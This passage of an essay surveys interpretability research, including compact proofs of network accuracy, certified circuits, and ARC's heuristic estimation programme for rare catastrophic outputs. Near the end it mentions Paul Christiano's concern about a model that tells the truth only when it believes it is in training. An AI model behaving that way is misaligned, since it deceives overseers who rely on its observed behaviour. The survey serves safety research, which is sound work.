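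Physicists can simplify a large grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, by dividing it into blocks of nine and replacing each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the nine do. They then work out how strongly neighbouring blocks influence each other, and repeat the process. Each round gives a coarser description with its own set of influences. Influences that grow from round to round are called *relevant*, and those that shrink are called *irrelevant*. An influence that halves every round is about a thousand times weaker after ten rounds, and physicists can drop it with a known, small error.

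Greenspan and colleagues want a similar procedure for networks. A small sparse autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. If the finer differences were irrelevant, in the physicists' sense, to some behaviour, someone interpreting the network could ignore them and bound the resulting error.

So far this is a research agenda without such a guarantee. In a magnet, the neighbouring parts and the fine details are obvious, but in a language model one could order details by length of text, by layer or by the amount of variation they account for. Greenspan and colleagues expect that they will have to discover which ordering suits a given network. The amount of variation can be a poor guide, since the differences Baker and colleagues found between heads lay in the small share of variation that the main pattern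 did not account for.

Relevance also depends on the inputs, so a worst-case guarantee has to specify which inputs it covers. In the toy network, the stray thousands-place weight has no effect on numbers below 1,000, so any bound based only on those numbers would allow an interpreter to discard it.

### Explaining mechanisms by how they arose

Biologists often say that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Simon and colleagues, following a 2022 argument by Naomi Saphra, suggest that we may likewise understand networks' mechanisms best through the training that produced them.

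For example, halfway through training, a network that groks modular addition contains both a memorised table and a partly built set of waves, though the task requires only one of them. A researcher who saw the network only at that point would have trouble explaining why it has both without knowing its training history.

Researchers don't always need a network's training history to identify its mechanism. Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier algorithm from the finished weights and didn't need earlier checkpoints. Training history is more useful for explaining why a network has one mechanism rather than another, such as copying rather than memorising.

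It can also mislead, because one event can precede another without causing it. In Reddy's experiments, attention to labels in general rose before the jump, but the jump could happen without it. Singh (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, tested causes more directly by holding chosen activations fixed throughout training to see what still developed. This identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the induction head and help explain its timing.

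Even the event to be predicted can be hard to define. Researchers had described the formation of induction heads as a single sharp transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* separates it from a second change, in which heads start to direct much of their attention to the first token. In the two models trained on the same text, this second change reached its halfway point after 264 billion and 419 billion tokens, more than ten times as late as the induction circuit.

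## Explanations turned into proofs of accuracy

Researchers can also ask what a mechanism guarantees, regardless of how it arose. Suppose the toy network's units weights have settled at +1 and −1, its tens weights are all within 0.2 of zero, and its hundreds weights are all within 0.1. The tens and hundreds places can then shift the total by at most 0.3, which is too little to outweigh the units place. This proves that the network gets every number below 1,000 right. Checking the proof requires inspecting thirty weights, while testing every number directly requires 1,000 runs. The proof does not extend to four-digit numbers, because the stray +3 weight in the thousands place can outweigh the units place.

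Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) generalised this kind of reasoning in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proposed that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs with less computation than running it on every input would take.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a program, given any network's weights, outputs a number no greater than that network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one particular network. The program's shortcuts are based on the explanation of how the network works, and a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

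The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. Brute force, which runs the network on every input, gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations and needs no understanding of the network. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation at all. A good explanation should give a bound well above zero with far fewer operations than brute force. The length of the proof then measures how far the explanation compresses the network's behaviour, and the tightness of the bound (its ratio to the true accuracy) measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations in interpretability, recommends compact proofs as a way to grade accuracy and simplicity together.

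This standard is less subjective than counting the units in a circuit. It would also presumably penalise the intricate alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network with random weights, since someone would have to check such a map input by input. It is of little use for the tiny XOR network, because checking every input takes only four runs. The standard doesn't rely on a theory of learning, so if it works, interpretability can get part of the grounding it needs without one.

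### Finding the largest of four numbers

The test case was Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starts. Each has one attention head and no other layers, and their average accuracy over all inputs is 99.92%.

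The head attends most to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. Attention is exponential in the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the input 50, 47, 47, 47, the 50 gets 93% of the attention, and in 50, 49, 49, 49 it gets 53%. The head reliably copies numbers above about 6, and the largest of the four numbers falls outside that range in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head have little effect.

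Checking every input by brute force takes about 140 trillion operations. The first shortcut relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of two distracting numbers cannot cause a larger error than the worse of them would alone. For example, if the network is right on 12, 12, 50, 7 and on 31, 31, 50, 7, it must also be right on 12, 31, 50, 7. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

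A more aggressive shortcut checks pairs. Suppose the largest number is 50 and appears once, the last is 7, and the other two are at most 47. There are 6,912 such inputs. Attention depends mainly on size, so the other two numbers get little of it and their exact values should hardly matter. The proof assumes that they draw as much attention as any allowed number could and that copying them does as much damage as any allowed number could, even if no single number does both. If the model would still output 50, the proof counts all 6,912 inputs as correct; otherwise it counts them all as wrong.

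| Proof for K = 4 | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

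The last column gives the number of values one would still have to measure to determine the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. For the brute-force proof, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The averaging trick handles parts of the network that vary together. Suppose one part contributes +10 or −10 and another always contributes the opposite, so that they sum to zero. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −20. If we first move the average of one part over to the other, the worst case is zero. The trick doubles the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation, so a poor bound may be due to a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation.

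Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the pair-based proof. Strategies that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to need less computation, and proofs that needed less computation gave looser bounds. The tightness of a bound also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the network. Strategies that replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern gave tighter bounds for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, but the correlation was modest, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case.

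The proofs save more computation over brute force as K grows. The team trained 604 more networks with K equal to 5, 10 or 20. At K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is the strongest result in the paper, because testing could not cover all those inputs. But the networks are very simple, and the researchers concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into how these networks work.

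### Why small errors add up

If the proof doesn't multiply out the attention matrices, the accuracy it guarantees falls to 31.6%, although the networks are as accurate as before. Gross and colleagues call the cause *compounding structureless errors*. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. After the main patterns are removed from each matrix, the remainders look like noise, and the researchers have no short argument that they stay small when multiplied together.

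Suppose a total contains 100 errors, each +1 or −1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the size of the total is typically around √100 = 10. A proof can't assume this cancellation, because the weights are fixed numbers and training might have given all the errors the same sign. It has to allow for a total of 100. With 10,000 errors, the typical total is around 100 and the worst is 10,000. Multiplication makes the bounds even looser. If the bounds on four factors are each three times too large, the bound on their product is 81 times too large.

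For one of the networks, the researchers compared several ways of bounding the combined error in the attention scores.

| Method | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders out | 1.85 |
| Best shortcut | 5.67 |
| Multiply the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Shortcut whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the remainders | 2,732 |

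On this scale, the attention score rises by about 7 for each step up in the number. The true error is too small to make the head confuse neighbouring numbers, while an error of 2,732 would be about six times the score's total rise from 0 to 63. The proof that guarantees 31.6% accuracy uses the method that gives 97, or about 14 steps. Only about 39% of inputs have a largest number at least 14 above all the others, so one would expect a guarantee of roughly that size.

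Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise does not build up across a network's layers. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of the typical case, the approach taken by ARC, which funded their project.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The Max-of-K networks use only attention, whereas networks that learn the pizza algorithm for modular addition also have neurons between their inputs and outputs. Earlier researchers had relied solely on running the network on every input to check what those neurons do. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons carry out numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

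Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own starting angle φ. The angle of its output weights is almost exactly twice φ. Adding up many such neurons with evenly spread angles approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle, k includes the factor 2π/59 for addition modulo 59, and ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The right-hand side is the familiar clock score, which the pizza algorithm then scales down when a and b are far apart on the circle. Each neuron supplies the height of one rectangle, and its weights set the width.

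The certificate bounds how far the sum over neurons can be from the integral. It covers only the part of the ReLU that does the non-linear work, and it doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy. But it holds for every a, b and c, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers. A proven limit of 1 or more on the relative error would be worthless. For the main network's four frequencies, the proven limits range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors are between 0.03 and 0.05. One known reason for the gap is that errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse next to it, and Yip and colleagues have no computationally efficient way to prove how much.

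They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The analysis also corrected the earlier description of these networks. The clock formula fits the main network's outputs better overall than the pizza formula does (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons also carry a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency, which contributes most to the right answer when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza score is zero.

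### A proof that chose between two explanations

Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks that learn to combine the operations of a group do so by matrix multiplication. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the networks instead use *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn the explanations into proofs of accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

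The main example is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs of inputs. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors that every rearrangement only shuffles. The simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. An idealised network built from such sets treats all pairs alike, so running it on one pair is enough to check all 14,400. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised network's. The real network is proved correct on a pair if the idealised network scores the right answer above every other by more than that bound.

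Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of them perfectly accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of them. When the researchers examined the networks where the proof failed, they found that many departed from the explanation in ways they had not known about, such as leaving out some of the required pairs of vectors.

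Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Causal interventions had been less decisive. Stander and colleagues had reported interventions that supported the explanation, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network for which it could not be true. Wu and colleagues caution that a bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound, which is strong evidence, is for one, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a proof and may do it badly. The new account includes the parts of the coset explanation that were correct.

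So compact proofs can help identify a network's mechanism by ranking rival explanations, at least when one supports a much better guarantee. They would not distinguish between two explanations that support equally short and tight proofs.

### Circuits with guarantees

In 2026, several groups certified that an interpretation matches the network, or that the interpretation is stable, rather than that the network gives right answers. Two of them used general-purpose verification software, which bounds a network's outputs over a continuous region of inputs, and another used random sampling.

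Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in small image classifiers. They give the whole network and a candidate circuit the same input, and use software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the chosen ones. A second proof guarantees that the circuit still matches the network when the discarded parts are patched with any values they could take on images in such a region.

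Circuits found in the usual way, by testing sample images, often failed the first requirement. Depending on the dataset, 9.5% to 46.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, and on average they had at most about three more components. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with under a second for the usual method.

Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. In a toy example, six components compute x₂ when their outputs are combined by XOR. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which also combine to give x₂. Neither of these circuits has a redundant component, and they have no components in common. A proof that a circuit is faithful and has no redundant components therefore doesn't show that it is the only such circuit.

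A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random, run any circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves it out. If p is the probability of deleting each example, no change of up to

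r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

examples, rounded down, can reverse a decision. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The reason is that all five changed examples are deleted in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the runs, so the changes can affect at most 41% of them. A component with 95% of the votes still keeps at least 54%. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the researchers estimate the votes from a limited number of runs.

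The certificate covers only stability, so a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass. The experiments showed improvements that the theorem does not guarantee. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images from different sources, and used fewer neurons. In a circuit for crocodiles, the method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds.

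*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which imitate a layer of neurons, can depart from a language model's own computation when synonyms replace words in the input. Both tools are simpler stand-ins for parts of the model, so their features are informative only if the tools match the original. In GPT-2, the match gets worse in later layers. Deliberately chosen inputs also produced larger mismatches in later layers, so the software's limits are not the only cause.

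Retraining one autoencoder with this test in mind cut the certified mismatch by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. Some of this instability probably comes from the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. The software cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build the region of activations for each layer separately, and their guarantees cover only individual layers.

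### Proofs about finished weights

All these certificates start from a finished network and would be equally valid if someone had written its weights by hand, so they can't explain why training produced the mechanism. Nichani and colleagues' theorem about induction heads does derive a mechanism from gradient descent, but for a heavily simplified transformer, while a compact proof applies to the weights that training produced.

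Wu and colleagues used one architecture and one task for their group networks, yet only about half of the networks learned the clean version of the circuit. The proofs identify which ones did. Some of the others had higher loss and larger weights, and the researchers suggest that training got stuck at a poorer solution, but the proofs don't predict when that will happen.

Their explanation does suggest why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the group much more often than another of the same dimension. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its set. The smallest set for the common representation has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the rare one has ten, so its circuit needs 100. Across all the representations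 of this group, networks more often learn those with smaller sets. Training therefore seems more likely to produce circuits that need fewer neurons, but Wu and colleagues infer this from a count of trained networks and do not derive it from gradient descent.

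## Explanations turned into numerical predictions

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case, even when small errors would typically cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, would rather predict the typical case and accept that the prediction could be wrong. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls this kind of argument a *heuristic explanation*. One starts by assuming that the parts of a computation are unrelated, and drops the assumption wherever someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the right guess if the digits have no hidden pattern.

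While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the proof that checks three numbers at a time, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but unlike those bounds, they can be too high.

### The presumption of independence

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He asks what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number.

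Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers at random and find that 520 do. If we assume the other numbers resemble the ones we checked, we get a sampling estimate of 52%. For a heuristic estimate, we instead assume that each number is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. We then count the 1,000 known answers and use one half for each remaining number, which gives 50.000002%.

The heuristic estimate is far better here. Mathematicians have long known that the fraction approaches one half. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the imbalance grows barely faster than it would for coin tosses. For a billion tosses, the typical imbalance is about 33,000, or 0.003% of the total. The method is meant to produce the estimate without any of this mathematics.

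ARC thinks that when the presumption of independence gives a badly wrong answer, there is a structural reason that someone could point out and include in the estimate. This is the *no-coincidence principle*, a name that ARC's Paul Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, if a random circuit of reversible logic gates shuffles the 16 possible states of four bits at random, the chance that it leaves every state unchanged is 1 in 16!, or about 1 in 21 trillion. Anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

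A network that classifies new photographs correctly is surprising in the same way, so the principle implies that its success has an explanation. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising computational result in mathematics and physics. That is decent evidence, though most of those results were far simpler than a language model. The principle is also hard to refute, because any unexplained phenomenon may have an explanation that nobody has found yet.

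### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

The first term counts the facts that the explanation uses but does not account for. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon remains given those facts. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines them. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

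| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries 1 bit of surprise, like a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise of each TRUE to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree and raises the probability of TRUE to 78%, but stating it takes 15 more bits, so it saves almost nothing overall. Adding the pattern of ANDs and ORs shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

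This is close to the two-part descriptions in theories of compression. By this criterion, a lookup table counts as an explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise, which is presumably true for the networks that memorised random labels. ARC also suggested comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. In a trained network, the selection happened during training, and ARC proposed using gradient descent to find an explanation with low total surprise while the network trains.

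### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants numerical predictions because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple scheme for making a model safe. Developers would build a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not, search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to make such outputs less likely. Both the search and the training need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even when that probability is tiny.

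Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model's structure can tell that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

We would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one catastrophe by sampling, but only about a million times per condition to see each of the three conditions once, or three million runs in all. Probabilities estimated from so few occurrences would be rough. Running the model 100 million times per condition would reduce the typical error on each estimate to about 10%, and would still take only a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸ runs.

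The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, their separate probabilities would be the same as before, but the true probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this hope into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every setting of the weights θ there is a short explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

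1. G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. G is at least as accurate as sampling, in the sense that

   average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M_θ(c, x)]² ≤ ε² · average over c of [variance over x of M_θ(c, x)]

3. G is mechanistic.

M_θ(c, x) is the number that the network with weights θ outputs on c and x, which are both strings of random bits. Given the *context* c, the estimator has to predict the average output over all values of x. "Short" means that π is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, which is 10,000 samples when ε = 0.01. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25, so the squared error may be at most 0.000025, a typical error of half a percentage point.

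Without the random context c, the explanation could contain the right answer and the estimator could copy it. The explanation has to work for nearly all contexts, so a short one cannot list every answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, the estimator must derive the average from the network's structure, without treating cases it has not examined as similar to those it has. It may run the network on some inputs, but each result can change only that input's contribution to the average. Suppose a rough argument puts the average at 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Its new estimate is 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. Winer applies the same rule to the network's parts, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to assume they are correlated in general. The rule is needed because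 a model could behave well on every sample anyone is likely to draw and still fail on a rare input.

ARC uses a hypothetical circuit to show how such a restricted estimator could keep up with sampling. The circuit has 100 input bits and, by a simple argument, should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, an explanation that includes this reuse lets the estimator correct for it without any runs. Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the bits, with 49% of their 1,024 combinations happening to give 1 for no further reason. An explanation that identifies those ten bits still lets the estimator check all the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it does slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this,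 ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, but it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

An algorithm must be able to use these explanations, but people don't have to understand them, so an explanation may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. ARC therefore doesn't need Ayonrinde and Jaburi's assumption that humans can understand most of what networks do. For the same reason, a researcher may get a successful estimate without learning which features or circuits the network has.

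### Results for random weights

So far, ARC's clearest successes are on problems where all the numbers are random. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for several of these problems. One problem is to estimate the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, which is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". If each clause counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the product of these values is 1 only when every clause is true, hence the "products" in the title.

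A clause of three variables is false for one assignment in eight. If clauses were independent, two would both be true with probability 7/8 × 7/8, or 76.6%. But "a or b or c" and "not a or d or e" can't both be false, because the first is false only if a is false and the second only if a is true, so the probability that both are true is exactly 75%. For "a or b or c" and "a or d or e", which are more likely to be false together than independent clauses are, it is 78.1%. ARC's method multiplies in one clause at a time, and after each step it replaces the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. This keeps the connections that involve few variables and drops those that involve more. Similar methods estimate the share of directions that lie on the right side of a set of random planes, and the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant.

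*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution. An MLP is a neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function, in this case a ReLU.

The method is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third measure how lopsided the distribution is. If a normal value with mean 0 and variance 1 passes through a ReLU, the result has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The next layer takes weighted sums of many such results, and simple arithmetic gives the mean and variance of each sum. A sum of many weakly related terms is nearly normal, so the calculation can start again at the next ReLU.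 Covariances and higher cumulants correct for the errors in this approximation. The method continues to the last layer without running the network on any input. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, in theory and in practice.

The computation required limits how many cumulants one can keep. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 pairs and 16.8 million triples. As a rough rule, tracking triples is worthwhile only when the sampling it is meant to outperform would use at least 16.8 million runs.

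### The estimation challenge

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened this problem to the public. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on computation. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, although its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

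Contrary to that expectation, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase had 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers chose networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

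*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a method that was in about tenth place in September. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, had a mean squared error of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants reduced the error to 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, and adding a rough version of the fourth halved it again. On the contest's score, which combines error with computation, 504aldo reported an advantage of about 200-fold over pure sampling. When the program kept only the last four layers' contributions to the third cumulants, the error rose to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, so small departures from normality in early layers still mattered at the end of the network. The method uses some constants fitted on eight example networks, so it is not purely a deduction from the weights.

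Whether deduction outperforms sampling depends on the shape of the network, even when the weights are random. Greater depth only adds computation to sampling, but in deduction the errors from dropped cumulants can build up from layer to layer.

### A stronger conjecture fails

The matching sampling principle is hard to prove or refute because "mechanistic" has no definition. ARC spent about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute. The squared error from N random samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This series grows without limit, but very slowly, reaching about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total error is finite, which requires it to beat sampling by a small, logarithmic factor. If that were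 true, researchers could have searched for estimators that meet this formal standard without having to define "mechanistic".

On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and the team verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The team had found estimators that meet the standard for random formulas and some other problems, but if the conjecture is false, no general method can exist.

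Hilton and colleagues correctly say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling. They acknowledge, however, that the result makes a simple formal substitute less likely. The standard also had another flaw, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often meet it without being mechanistic. ARC therefore still lacks a definition of its central term, "mechanistic", which its programme might otherwise have provided. Hilton and colleagues call the project a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them.

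### Trained networks

| Problem | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, planes and permanents | Random | Mechanistic estimates compete with sampling |
| Wide networks | Random | Mechanistic estimates beat sampling, but less depth is better |
| Two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer | First layer random, second trained | Partly solved by late 2025 |
| Max-of-K | Trained | A person wrote an explanation that gives good estimates |
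| AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny models | Trained | Some models still resist full explanation |

Hilton compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights. He expects that step to be much harder.

In a random two-layer network, high-order cumulants tend to be small, so an estimator can safely drop them. In a trained network, the second layer's weights can combine the hidden neurons in a way that makes those cumulants large. ARC therefore wants the explanation to supply a table of coefficients that express the network's final sum as a polynomial in its inputs. The estimator would use the table to compute the cumulants it needs, each of which is an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate these sums by brute force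 in the time available. ARC had made only partial progress on hidden layers that are large but not enormous, and none of this covers networks in which the first layer is also trained.

AlgZoo illustrates the same point without theorems, since its models are small enough for ARC to inspect every weight. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use learned structure. He added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

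ARC has an older positive result on trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about its work on rare outputs of language models, reports that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling. This requires much less than a full explanation. The team then moved to random networks because they are simpler.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

The matching sampling principle is only that a good explanation exists. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", there should also be a way to find it: for every training algorithm, an explaining algorithm that observes the same training run and produces the explanation in a similar amount of time. If the two algorithms took equally long, producing the explanation would double the total computing time.

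One reason to observe training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the finished code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the training could have noted each piece of structure as it formed. This is a worst case, since ordinary training has no evident tendency to scramble weights, and Nanda and colleagues read the Fourier algorithm for modular addition from finished weights without much trouble.

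Another reason is luck. Suppose a training procedure tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Nothing in that network's structure explains its high output, and an estimate of its average output from the weights alone would probably be too low. An explainer with access to the search could include the fact that the network was the best of a million.

Unlike the compact proofs in the previous section, ARC's version needs an account of training. ARC would record what happened in one particular run, whereas learning mechanics and singular learning theory try to predict what training will do before it starts.

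### From explanation to generalisation

As Christiano describes it, ARC's goal is to find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour during training, use it to predict how the network will behave on new kinds of input, and use those predictions to define a better loss function.

For example, the weights of the toy network introduced at the start let one deduce that the stray +3 in the thousands place causes errors on the numbers from 4,000 to 4,999. Ordinary training never corrects the fault, because no training number has a thousands digit. If the loss also included the predicted error on four-digit numbers, reducing the stray weight would lower the loss, so training could remove it. Christiano is concerned with a more worrying case, a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

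Most other work on generalisation tries to change the data, architecture or regularisers so that good behaviour carries over to new inputs. ARC would instead build a loss that directly measures behaviour on those inputs, including inputs that nobody can produce in a laboratory. Christiano accepts that this is still an attempt to understand and shape generalisation.

He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent can find networks with complicated behaviour, so he hopes a similar search could find explanations of that behaviour. He gives this second bet less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work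 obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't.

These odds seem about right to me for the first bet and, if anything, too high for the second. The history of mathematics supports both, since mathematicians have usually managed to explain the phenomena they found. But they found those phenomena by hand, one at a time, while a language model may combine thousands of rules of thumb that gradient descent found simultaneously. ARC's results on random networks are weak evidence about this, because no search produced the weights, so there is hardly anything to explain.

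### Objections from a former insider

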